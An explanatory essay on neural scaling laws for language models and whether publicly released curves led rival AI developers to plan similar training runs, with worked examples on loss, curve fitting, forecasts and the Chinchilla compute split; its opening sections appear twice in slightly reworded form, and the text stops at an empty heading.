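# Published scaling laws as a shared planning guide for rival AI developers

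## What a scaling law is and why publishing one matters to rivals

In machine learning, a scaling law is a formula that relates a neural network's performance to the resources used to train it. Researchers find one by training many small models and fitting a curve to the results. The best-known laws for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, appeared in research papers that anyone could read. So for some years, the companies competing to build the most capable models could use the same curves to decide how large to make the next one. This may have kept them moving at a similar pace, or it may have mattered little compared with other things they shared, such as chip suppliers and a close view of each other's products.

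Three papers stand out. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (December 2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese search company Baidu reported that error falls along the same kind of regular curve in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (January 2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published curves for the Transformer, the type of network used in today's language models. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (March 2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at Google's DeepMind laboratory revised the advice on how to divide a budget between a bigger model and more training text.

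### Tokens, parameters, compute and loss

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The developer runs an enormous body of text through the model and keeps adjusting the model so that the tokens that actually came next would have received a higher probability. The result is a base model, which is trained further on conversations and tasks before its public release. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes most of the field's other techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that the simple process of pretraining produces.

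A model's size is its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run. Kaplan's team estimated that a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, needs about six operations per parameter per training token. Two are the multiplication and addition as a token passes forward through the network. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes roughly twice as many. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its run took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion operations, or 3 × 10²³.

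Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate it by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results. The article's example sentence is "I really like chocolate". Suppose a small model and a larger one read it from left to right and give the three words after "I" the following (invented) probabilities.

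| Next word | Small model: probability | −ln | Larger model: probability | −ln |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| really | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| like | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| chocolate | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| **Loss (average)** | | **1.46** | | **1.00** |

The larger model had a lower average loss on the sentence. Researchers also call this average the cross-entropy or the log-perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a loss of 1.46 corresponds to a perplexity of about 4.3, as if the model were choosing each time among 4.3 equally likely words. To stop a model from scoring well by memory, researchers measure loss on text they have kept out of training. Kaplan's team held back 660 million tokens from a collection of 23 billion.

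No model will reach a loss of zero on real text, because people's next words are partly unpredictable. For example, "I really like" could end in thousands of ways. The lowest loss that any amount of scaling could reach is the loss floor, and a model's loss above that floor is its excess loss. Loss measures only prediction. As Raschka notes, it does not measure how many tasks a model can complete, though it has tracked people's sense of real-world performance surprisingly well.

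### Why a power law looks like a straight line

In a power law, one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. For excess loss L and training compute C, the law is L = a·C⁻ᵇ, where a and b are constants that researchers fit to measurements. Ten times the compute always shrinks L by the same proportion. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = log a − b·log C, a straight line with slope −b. On a chart with logarithmic axes, the measurements therefore fall along a straight line, which anyone can extend with a ruler past the largest model yet trained.

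The slope of the line greatly affects the cost of improving a model. The Baidu group plotted error against the amount of training data. For image classification the slope was −0.31, so about nine times the data would halve the error. For models that predict whole words it was about −0.066, so ten times the text multiplies the loss by 0.86, and halving the loss would take almost 40,000 times the text. Progress in language would therefore be predictable but very expensive.

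In the same experiments, two quite different network designs for word prediction had nearly identical slopes, and a better design or training procedure generally lowered the line without changing its slope. This finding mattered more to competitors because, if it holds, a company can expect to improve at the same rate as a rival without copying the rival's design. The evidence was suggestive at best, since it came from a handful of designs, all older than the Transformers that now dominate.

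Hestness and colleagues found that the straight line holds only over a middle range. Before it, a model has too little data to do better than guess, and after it, the curve flattens near a floor, though they had not yet reached the flat part on any real application. The laws came from measurement rather than theory, and earlier mathematical work had mostly predicted slopes of −0.5 or −1, far steeper than the ones the group measured. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, notes more generally that a scaling law may summarise behaviour without a complete causal account of it. A developer who extends the line is therefore relying on a pattern that has held so far.

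### What a rival gets from a published curve

Finding a scaling law is expensive, but anyone can read a published one for free. The Baidu measurements took the equivalent of roughly 50 years of computing on a single graphics chip, and Hoffmann's team trained more than 400 models. The final large run costs even more. According to the DeepMind paper, a developer can typically afford to train such a model only once, so a law that forecasts the result from small, cheap runs is valuable. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI used one to predict GPT-4's final loss from much smaller models.

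A competitor cannot reuse all of a published forecast. Kaplan and colleagues warn that some of their constants depend on the vocabulary and on how the text is cut into tokens, and have no deeper meaning, so a competitor has to repeat some of the small runs on its own data. It can still reuse the shape of the curve, a rough idea of its slope, and some confidence that the curve will continue for another factor of ten or a hundred. I suspect that confidence is the most valuable of the three, because a manager needs it before approving a very large training run, and a long published trend supplies it better than any amount of in-house work on small models.

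## What a scaling law is and why publishing one matters to rivals

In machine learning, a scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a neural network's performance to the resources spent on training it. Researchers find one by training many small models and fitting a curve to the results. The best-known laws for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, appeared in research papers that anyone could read. So for some years, companies competing to build the most capable models could consult the same curves when deciding how large to make the next one. That may have kept them moving at a similar pace, or it may have mattered little compared with other things they shared, such as chip suppliers and a close view of each other's products.

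Three papers stand out. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, December 2017), from the Chinese search company Baidu, reported that error falls along the same kind of regular curve in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, January 2020), from OpenAI, gave curves for the Transformer, the type of network on which today's language models rest. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, March 2022), from Google's laboratory DeepMind, revised the advice on how to divide a budget between a bigger model and more training text.

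### Tokens, parameters, compute and loss

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. The developer gathers an enormous body of text, runs it through the model, and keeps adjusting the model so that it gives a higher probability to the tokens that actually came next. The result is a base model, which the developer trains further on conversations and tasks before releasing it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes most of the field's other techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that this one simple process produces.

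A model's size is the number of its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in the whole training run. For a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every token, Kaplan's team estimated about six operations per parameter per training token. The forward pass through the network takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about four. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its run took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion operations, or 3 × 10²³.

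Loss measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, calculates it by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results. Raschka's example sentence is "I really like chocolate". Suppose a small model and a larger one process it from left to right and give the three words after "I" the following (invented) probabilities.

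| Next word | Small model: probability | −ln | Larger model: probability | −ln |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| really | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| like | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| chocolate | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Loss (average) | | 1.46 | | 1.00 |

Researchers also call this average the cross-entropy or the log-perplexity. Perplexity is the same quantity with the logarithm undone, so a loss of 1.46 corresponds to a perplexity of about 4.3, as if the model were choosing each time among 4.3 equally likely words. Researchers measure loss on text kept out of training so that a model can't score well by memory. Kaplan's team held back 660 million tokens from a collection of 23 billion.

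No model will reach a loss of zero on real text, because people's next words are partly unpredictable. For example, "I really like" could end in thousands of ways. The loss floor is the lowest loss that any amount of scaling could reach, and a model's excess loss is how far its loss is above that floor. Loss measures only how well a model predicts text. As Raschka notes, it does not measure how many tasks a model can complete, though it has tracked people's sense of real-world performance surprisingly well.

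### Why a power law looks like a straight line

In a power law, one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. The power law relating excess loss L to training compute C is L = a·C⁻ᵇ, where a and b are constants that researchers fit to measurements. Each tenfold increase in compute shrinks L by the same proportion. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = log a − b·log C, so the measurements fall along a straight line with slope −b on a chart with logarithmic axes. Anyone can extend that line past the largest model yet trained.

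The slope of the line determines how much data, and so how much money, an improvement takes. The Baidu group plotted error against the amount of training data and measured a slope of about −0.066 for models that predict whole words. At that slope, ten times the text multiplies the loss by 0.86, and halving the loss would take almost 40,000 times the text, so progress in language would be dependable but very expensive. For image classification the slope was −0.31, and about nine times the data would halve the error.

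In the same experiments, two quite different network designs for word prediction had nearly identical slopes, and a better design or training procedure generally moved the line down without changing its slope. This mattered more to a competitor because, if it holds, a company can expect to improve at a rival's rate without copying the rival's design. The evidence for word prediction came from only a few designs, none of them a Transformer, so it was suggestive at best.

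The straight line covers only the middle of the curve that Hestness and colleagues describe. At first a model has too little data to do better than guess, and eventually the curve flattens near the lowest possible error, though they had not yet reached that point on any real application. The laws were not derived from theory, and earlier mathematical work had mostly predicted slopes of −0.5 or −1, far steeper than most of those the group measured. Zhao (2026) notes more generally in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a scaling law may summarise behaviour without fully explaining what causes it. A developer who extends the line is therefore relying on a pattern that has held so far.

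### What a rival gets from a published curve

Finding a scaling law is expensive, but rivals can read a published one for free. The Baidu measurements used roughly 50 years of graphics-chip time, and Hoffmann's team trained more than 400 models. The final large run costs even more, and the DeepMind researchers note that a developer can typically afford to train such a model only once. A law that forecasts the result from cheap small runs is therefore valuable. OpenAI used one to predict GPT-4's final loss from much smaller models, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

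A competitor can take from a published scaling law the shape of the curve, a rough idea of its slope, and some confidence that the trend will continue. The confidence is probably the most useful, since a manager needs it before approving a very large run, and a long published trend supports it better than a few small in-house models do. Kaplan and colleagues warn that some of their constants depend on the vocabulary and tokenization and have no deeper meaning, so a competitor still has to repeat some of the small runs on its own data.

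Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that scaling laws turned model-building from trial and error into something closer to engineering, where a developer can estimate what a result will cost and compare that with what it is worth. They wrote that many institutions had begun building large models "in response to the predictability afforded by scaling laws", and also because the models could be used in products that make money.

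Published scaling laws also help rivals measure each other. A researcher can use one to estimate how much of the advantage of another company's published model comes from size alone and how much from better methods. When OpenAI released loss figures for its own base models in November 2026, Pachocki conceded that doing so "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand".

### The roadmap claim

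The roadmap claim is that public scaling laws led rival developers to plan similar training runs and reach similar capabilities at similar times. It has four steps: rivals who read the same curves make the same forecast, the forecast leads them to similar plans, similar plans lead to similar timing, and the effect weakens when publication stops. Ganguli's group came close to asserting the first two steps in 2022. They predicted that ever-larger models would proliferate, which is a weaker claim than that the models would arrive together.

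Several developers want AI systems that can do AI research, and a company whose models speed up its own research could pull ahead of the rest. A developer that got there a year before the others could use the year to widen its lead, or spend some of it on testing and safeguards. If three or four get there within a few months of one another, none will have a long enough lead to impose terms on the others or to slow down alone for long without being overtaken. Partly for this reason, Pachocki wants developers to compare losses, as a step towards a shared scientific basis for pacing the work.

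The claim that rivals make the same forecast would be stronger if separate teams, working with different data, fitted similar slopes and then predicted their large runs correctly. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) gives a reason for doubt. Its survey of published scaling laws found that researchers fit different equations and use different training set-ups and optimisation methods, and that each choice can change the law and the conclusions drawn from it, including the best ratio of tokens to parameters. The OpenAI and DeepMind papers disagree on that ratio. But the claim depends more on agreement than on accuracy, because developers who all trust the same mistaken curve will still make matching forecasts. The claim would fail if developers were privately working from different curves, or if a shared forecast of loss left them with different expectations about what the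 model would be able to do.

A shared forecast leads to similar plans only among companies with similar amounts of money. A scaling law predicts the loss a developer can reach with a given compute budget, but not the size of that budget, which, as Hoffmann and colleagues observe, usually depends on how many chips the developer has and for how long. At first sight, developers do seem to have made similar plans after GPT-3. Ganguli and colleagues show that announcements of dense models with 100 to 530 billion parameters spiked about a year after OpenAI announced GPT-3. These models came from AI21 Labs in Israel, Naver in Korea, Baidu, Huawei and Inspur in China, and DeepMind, Google, and Microsoft with NVIDIA. Several were trained on about 300 billion tokens, as GPT-3 was.

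However, imitation alone could explain all that, and the same authors list prestige among the motives for building large models. Model size is one way to tell imitation from trust in the curve. A company that merely copies will stop near the scale OpenAI had shown to work, while a company that trusts the curve will pay for a scale nobody has tried. Microsoft and NVIDIA's model, at 530 billion parameters, was three times the size of GPT-3. That fits trust in the curve, but the companies would also have built it if they simply wanted the largest model in the world. Internal forecasts and budget papers written before the runs would be better evidence than any list of models.

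A scaling law is harder to connect to rivals' timing than to their plans, because its horizontal axis is compute, data or parameters rather than time. Dates depend on how fast a company can raise money, buy chips and finish a run, so rivals will stay in step only if their compute grows at similar rates. Progress plotted against the calendar can look quite different from progress plotted against compute. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, and a curve fitted to compute could not have dated that change by itself. The link between shared scaling laws and timing would gain support if the gaps between rivals reaching the same level were short and roughly followed the differences in their compute. Long or erratic gaps between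 developers with equal compute would break it. Short gaps alone prove little, since hiring from one another and studying each other's released products would shorten them too.

The remaining evidence is what happens after the leading developers stop publishing, which is the closest thing to an experiment. If open papers kept rivals close together, the gaps between them should then widen. If the gaps stay as narrow as before, something else was probably keeping rivals close. The test is imperfect because the old papers are still available, so their curves remained useful after new ones stopped appearing. Knowledge also moves with people, and five of the ten people who wrote OpenAI's 2020 paper were also on the author list of the Anthropic paper two years later.

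Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so an unpublished method that lowers loss even slightly can be valuable. In OpenAI's 2020 fit, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, which means a method that cuts loss by 5 per cent has the same effect as using about 2.8 times the compute. Researchers call that factor a compute multiplier, and a developer's effective compute is its training compute times its multipliers. Two companies with identical chips and the same public curve can therefore differ nearly threefold in effective compute, and the one behind could not work out why from the published curve.

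## Forecasting the loss of a large run from small ones

The roadmap claim starts from a forecast of a planned run's loss. To make one, a developer trains a series of small models with the same design and mix of text, each using several times the compute of the one before. The developer tunes the training settings at each size, measures every model's loss on the same held-out text, fits a curve to the results and extends it to the compute budget of the large run. Once that run is under way, engineers compare its loss with the forecast. Small mistakes in training the smallest models cause larger errors in the forecast, so much of the skill lies in training the small models well.

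### Training the ladder

Kaplan and colleagues set the pattern for language models. They trained networks of 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. When they held the number of parameters fixed and changed the network's shape, for example by making it wider and shallower, the loss moved by only a few per cent, so a forecaster does not need a separate curve for every shape. They also left the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, out of the parameter count, which put models of different depths on one line instead of several.

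Training settings, called hyperparameters, matter much more than shape. One of the most important is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Metz's *On the Difficulty of Extrapolation with NN Scaling* describes an experiment at Google in which a fixed learning rate ruined a forecast. Metz chose the rate on three small image classifiers, then used it to train eight models of different widths. Their losses lay on a clean straight line across a more than hundredfold range, with no sign of trouble. A model a little over ten times wider than the largest of them then did far worse than the line predicted. Another 432 training runs, across 12 widths and 12 learning rates, showed that wider models need a smaller learning rate, and that with one the big model would have come close to the forecast.

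Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, measured how much tuning small models need before they can be used to forecast the loss of larger ones. They trained language models of 4 million to 34 million parameters with randomly drawn settings, kept the best results at each size, and tried to forecast the loss of models with up to 268 million. With four random settings per size, they could see no scaling law. With 16 the fit was unreliable, with 64 the law was visible but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. Small models were more sensitive to their settings than large ones. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of the random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. Careless tuning therefore tends to raise the loss of the smallest models most, which makes the curve look steeper than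 it is and the forecast for the large run too optimistic.

Thorough tuning at least takes little compute for small models. Compute grows with the square of model size when a developer raises parameters and tokens in proportion. Lourie and colleagues calculate that one run of a billion-parameter model takes as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million parameters. Nobody can tune the largest models that thoroughly, so developers rely on rules for adapting good settings from small models to larger ones. The Marin project, which trains models in the open, lowers the learning rate by a fixed formula as runs get longer, according to its *About Delphi*.

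### Fitting the curve and extending it

Kaplan's group fitted a separate power law for each resource. Loss was proportional to the number of parameters to the power −0.076 and to the number of training tokens to the power −0.095. When they chose the best model size for each compute budget, loss was proportional to compute to the power −0.050. Doubling the parameters therefore multiplied the loss by 0.95. The trend in compute held over eight orders of magnitude, with no sign of flattening at the largest compute budgets.

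These formulas have no loss floor, so they must fail if extended far enough. Kaplan and colleagues worked out roughly where this would happen. Their recipe for spending compute called for so little extra text that, beyond about 10²⁴ FLOP, it predicted a lower loss than that much text could produce. They estimated that the compute and text predictions cross at a loss of about 1.7, and warned that the position of the crossing could be off by a factor of ten either way.

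Later fits usually include the floor as a third constant, so that loss = floor + a·C⁻ᵇ. Suppose a developer's fit gives a floor of 1.70 and an excess loss of 0.30 at 10²³ FLOP, for a total of 2.00. For a run with a hundred times the compute, 10²⁵ FLOP, an exponent of 0.15 means the excess is multiplied by 100⁻⁰·¹⁵, or 0.50, and the forecast is 1.70 + 0.15 = 1.85. If the exponent is 0.13, the multiplier is 0.55 and the forecast is about 1.865.

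The two forecasts differ by less than one per cent, but on the steeper curve the developer would reach a loss of 1.865 with only 5.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Two rivals who fitted exponents of 0.15 and 0.13 would therefore expect nearly the same loss from the run, but their estimates of the compute needed to reach that loss would differ by a factor of about 1.85.

An exponent of 0.15 and OpenAI's 0.05 can both describe the same measurements. In its survey of the literature, *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports that nearly all studies that leave out the floor find a value near 0.05. On the steeper curve above, the loss at 10²⁰ FLOP is about 2.55, of which only 0.85 is excess over the floor. Since the floor does not shrink, the total loss falls proportionally a third as fast as the excess, as if its exponent were 0.05. Kaplan's largest runs used roughly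 10²¹ FLOP, so the two descriptions would have been hard to tell apart on that data. They diverge at larger scales. A developer who extended a straight line of slope −0.05 from 10²⁰ to 10²⁵ FLOP would forecast a loss of 1.43, far below the floor of about 1.7.

### Forecasts that met a real run

The best-known successful forecast is for GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes how OpenAI predicted the model's final loss by fitting a curve to smaller models trained by the same methods, each with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The curve levels off at a minimum loss. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began and used no partial results from that run. It measured loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. GPT-4's final loss fell on the curve, though the report gives no figure for the error.

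OpenAI credits the success mainly to its training methods, not to the published laws. Nobody can tune a run of that size extensively, so the company spent much of the project building methods that behave predictably at every scale. The forecast tested those methods as much as it tested the law. Rivals could not reproduce it from the report, which omits the model's size, compute, data and design, and plots compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. They did learn that OpenAI had extended a curve ten-thousandfold and that it had held.

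Meta offers the clearest public case of a competitor following the published method. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) cites both the OpenAI and the DeepMind papers, but Meta repeated the measurements itself. It trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters with budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP, found the size with the lowest loss at each budget, and extended the trend to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 3,800 times the largest of those budgets. The trend pointed to a model of 402 billion parameters, and Meta built one with 405 billion. Meta also extrapolated the probability that its models gave to correct answers on a set of test questions, and the forecast was only slightly below the finished model's result. Even so, Meta warned that scaling laws from small budgets can be noisy and unreliable.

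OpenAI and Meta both published their forecasts after they knew the outcome, so a reader cannot tell whether they had made others that missed. Marin registers its forecasts in advance. Its scaling law, fitted to models trained with 300 times less compute, predicted the final loss of a 25-billion-parameter model trained with 10²³ FLOP to within 0.2 per cent. In the worked example, an error of 0.2 per cent at 10²³ FLOP is equivalent to about 9 per cent of the compute, which is close enough to plan by. Marin then registered a loss of 2.252 for a mixture-of-experts model, a design that uses only some of its parameters on each token. The model had 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active at a time (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). Its final loss was lower than forecast. Both runs were small by commercial standards, with less than 1/300 of the compute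 of Llama 3.

A forecast is also useful while the large run is still training. Kaplan's group found that loss falls along a predictable curve within a single run, so the early part of the curve roughly predicts the end. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* applies the same idea to loss on mathematical text, fitting a curve to the first part of a run and predicting where it will finish. An engineer can compare that projection with the forecast from the ladder. If the run is heading for a worse loss, something may be wrong with the learning rate, the data or the code, and the developer can stop and investigate before spending the rest of the budget. Metz had heard that OpenAI often treats a departure from the power law in this way. However, a departure alone doesn't show whether the fault is in the run or in the curve.

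### How fragile a fit can be

The teams behind GPT-4 and Marin's models designed their series of smaller runs for forecasting. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025) studied forecasts from existing models instead. They collected results for 485 published models, grouped them into more than 40 families by shared design and training data, and fitted over 1,000 scaling laws. For each family, they fitted a law to all but the largest model and checked how well it predicted the largest.

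The best forecasts typically had an error of about 4 per cent, compared with an average of 18 per cent from assuming that the large model would be no better than the best small one. That is about as good as anyone could expect from the data, because training the same model again from a different random starting point can change its loss by up to 3.5 per cent. But a 4 per cent difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. In the worked example, a developer would get a loss 4 per cent above 2.00 with about a fifth of the budget. A developer can use a law with that error to judge whether a major design change helps, but not whether one company is slightly ahead of another.

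Marin's error was about twenty times smaller, probably because it used one recipe at every scale, whereas some of the model families in Choshen's collection were developed less consistently. One 6.9-billion-parameter model, for example, exists in two versions because its developers fixed inconsistencies in their code, and the two differ in loss by 40 per cent. A single outlier can distort a whole fit. For the same reason, Choshen and colleagues found that many small, partly trained models often give a better forecast than a few large ones.

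The loss floor is harder to estimate than the slope, because the small models' losses are all far above it. Lourie and colleagues repeated their fit several times, with a fresh sample of 128 runs at four sizes each time. The curves agreed near the data but diverged beyond it, and the estimates of the floor varied widely. The table uses two invented curves to show how this can happen. Curve A is the steeper one from the worked example. Curve B has a lower floor and a smaller exponent, set so that the two curves meet at 10¹⁹ and 10²² FLOP.

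| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss on curve A (floor 1.70, exponent 0.15) | Loss on curve B (floor 1.60, exponent 0.131) |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 2.894 | 2.894 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.546 | 2.557 |
| 10²¹ | 2.299 | 2.308 |
| 10²² | 2.124 | 2.124 |
| 10²³ | 2.000 | 1.987 |
| 10²⁵ | 1.850 | 1.812 |

Suppose the small runs stop at 10²² FLOP. Up to that point, the losses on curves A and B differ by at most 0.012, less than the variation of 0.02 that Kaplan's team estimated between runs with different random starting points. No developer could tell from the small runs which curve was right. At 10²⁵ FLOP the losses differ by 0.038, and a developer whose models follow curve A would need about seven times the compute to reach the loss predicted by curve B.

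The uncertainty can also change which design a developer chooses. Lourie and colleagues compared two versions of the Transformer that differ in where they place the normalisation layers, which keep the network's internal values within a steady range. If they let each version have its own floor, the older arrangement seemed likely to overtake the newer one at sizes beyond any they had tested. If they assumed a common floor, the newer one stayed ahead. Two companies with identical measurements could therefore choose different designs because they made different assumptions about a floor that neither had observed. Lourie and colleagues advise developers to trust the curves only near the data and to weigh other evidence, such as how hard each design is to tune.

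Published scaling laws often come without the details needed to check them. Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers and found that only 28 described the curve-fitting method and only 19 came with the analysis code. Most of the papers that gave the number of data points behind each law had fewer than 50. Only 13 of the 51 included models above 2 billion parameters, and researchers have not agreed on how far a law can safely be extrapolated.

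Hoffmann's team at DeepMind published the most influential scaling formula, nicknamed Chinchilla after the model they built with it. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*, the research group Epoch AI reconstructed the data and found that the formula fitted them poorly. DeepMind's reported margins of error were also far too narrow, since they would have required hundreds of thousands of observations and the team probably had about 400.

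Some errors come from the method, and more careful measurement would not remove them. At each compute budget, Meta's researchers fitted a parabola to the loss of models of different sizes and took its lowest point as the best size, a technique they took from DeepMind. Open Athena's *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* tested the technique on simulated data without noise. It found that when extra parameters and extra text reduce the loss at different rates, the fitted trend has the right slope but the wrong intercept. Teams that use the technique will tend to make the same error.

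Rivals might not keep using the same formula, since a company short of text may have good reason to use a different one from a company with plenty. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant (2026) proposes a formula for developers who have to train on the same text more than once because they don't have enough. It extrapolated more accurately than earlier formulas on every published set of language-model results that Bryant tested.

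### What a rival has to measure for itself

The clearest obstacle to reusing someone else's numbers is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, because the loss depends on how much text each token covers. On a sample of English, Meta's Llama 3 tokenizer averaged 3.94 characters per token, against 3.17 for the Llama 2 tokenizer. A model that predicts each character equally well under both would have a loss of 2.00 with the old tokenizer and about 2.49 with the new one. The training text also affects the loss, and Choshen and colleagues cite experiments in which a different kind of data changed it by about 10 per cent.

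Published constants can mislead even when nothing else has changed. Meta's formula for the best number of training tokens at a given compute budget has an exponent of 0.53 and a multiplier of 0.29. For Meta's planned budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the formula gives about 10.5 trillion tokens, but Meta forecast 16.55 trillion. Rounding probably explains much of the gap, because at that scale raising the exponent by 0.01 multiplies the answer by 1.8.

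A rival developer can sometimes forecast a large run from fewer small ones by borrowing constants from an earlier study. Choshen and colleagues found that all five constants in the standard formula often differ greatly from one family of models to the next. They then borrowed the two that describe the effect of model size and fitted only the others to a new family. This worked very well with the open OLMo models, where a single 1-billion-parameter training run predicted the loss of the 7-billion-parameter model to within 1 per cent. It failed with Meta's older OPT models, where predictions for the 175-billion-parameter model were off by 15 per cent from a model of 30 billion parameters and by 37 per cent from one of about 9 billion. Borrowed constants seem to work for short extrapolations, but developers deciding on a large budget need long ones.

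A serious competitor can afford to train its own ladder of small models. For *Predictable Scale (Part II)*, researchers trained about 1,000 language models to fit a refined scaling law, using roughly 3 million hours on NVIDIA's H100 chips, and released the code, data and results. The 16,000 H100s that Meta used to train Llama 3 could supply that many hours in about eight days. Most companies would need far fewer than 1,000 models, since the general shape of the curve is already public.

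## Dividing compute between model size and data, and the mistake rivals shared

A forecast of the loss at a given compute budget assumes that the developer uses the compute well, which mainly means balancing model size against the amount of training text. Training takes six operations per parameter per token, so a run with N parameters and D tokens needs C = 6ND operations, and for a fixed C, doubling the parameters halves the tokens. A model that is too large is trained on too little text to benefit from its size, while extra text soon stops helping much if the model is too small. The compute-optimal split lies in between and gives the lowest loss for that budget.

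In 2020, OpenAI published a rule for dividing compute between model size and data, and in 2022 DeepMind published a very different one. The change is a natural experiment for checking whether rivals planned their training runs from the published rules. If they did, they should have all made the 2020 rule's mistake and corrected it soon after the 2022 rule appeared.

### Solving for the best split

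Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind modelled the loss as

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

E is the loss floor. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. A, B, α and β are fitted constants.

Substituting D = C/(6N) leaves N as the only unknown. As N grows, the second term shrinks and the third grows, and the loss is lowest where αA/Nᵅ = βB/Dᵝ. At that point, 1 per cent more parameters would lower the loss by the same amount as 1 per cent more tokens. Solving for both quantities gives

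N = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half, so parameters and tokens should each grow with the square root of compute.

The table applies the formula to 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, the compute DeepMind used to train Gopher, its 280-billion-parameter model of 2021. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the formula to DeepMind's data and obtained the constants used here: E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366.

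| Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited parameters | Loss from limited text | Total loss, with floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 4.8 trillion | 0.126 | 0.048 | 1.991 |
| 72 billion | 1.33 trillion | 0.081 | 0.077 | 1.974 |
| 280 billion | 343 billion | 0.050 | 0.126 | 1.993 |
| 1 trillion | 96 billion | 0.032 | 0.200 | 2.050 |

The best split is about 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, or 18 tokens per parameter. With the same compute, models with 20 billion and 280 billion parameters would both finish within 1 per cent of the best loss. Even so, a developer who chose 280 billion parameters could have reached that model's loss with little more than half the compute by using a better split.

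### Three estimates and a correction

Hoffmann's team estimated the split in three ways. First, they trained models of 70 million to 10 billion parameters, each for four run lengths, and noted which model had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. The best model size grew in proportion to compute to the power 0.50. Second, they used the technique that Meta later borrowed, finding the lowest point on the curve of loss against model size at each of nine compute budgets, which gave an exponent of 0.49. Third, they fitted the formula above to all the final losses, which gave an exponent of 0.46.

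Besiroglu and colleagues, working for Epoch AI, recovered 240 of DeepMind's runs by reading the colours off a published chart, and found that the third estimate fit them poorly. The main cause was that DeepMind's fitting program averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped before it reached the best constants. One of the DeepMind paper's lead authors confirmed this. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone inflates the data term by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens. DeepMind's constants call for roughly 70 tokens per parameter, while the refit calls for about 20, in line with the other two methods.

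A rival that copied the constants from DeepMind's paper would have chosen a sensible model size but seriously underestimated the model's loss. At Gopher's compute budget, those constants give a model of 40 billion parameters, which by the refitted formula would finish only 0.003 above the best loss. But they predict a loss of 1.92, against 1.97 from the refit, and by the refitted formula a developer would need more than ten times the compute to reach 1.92.

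### Chinchilla against Gopher

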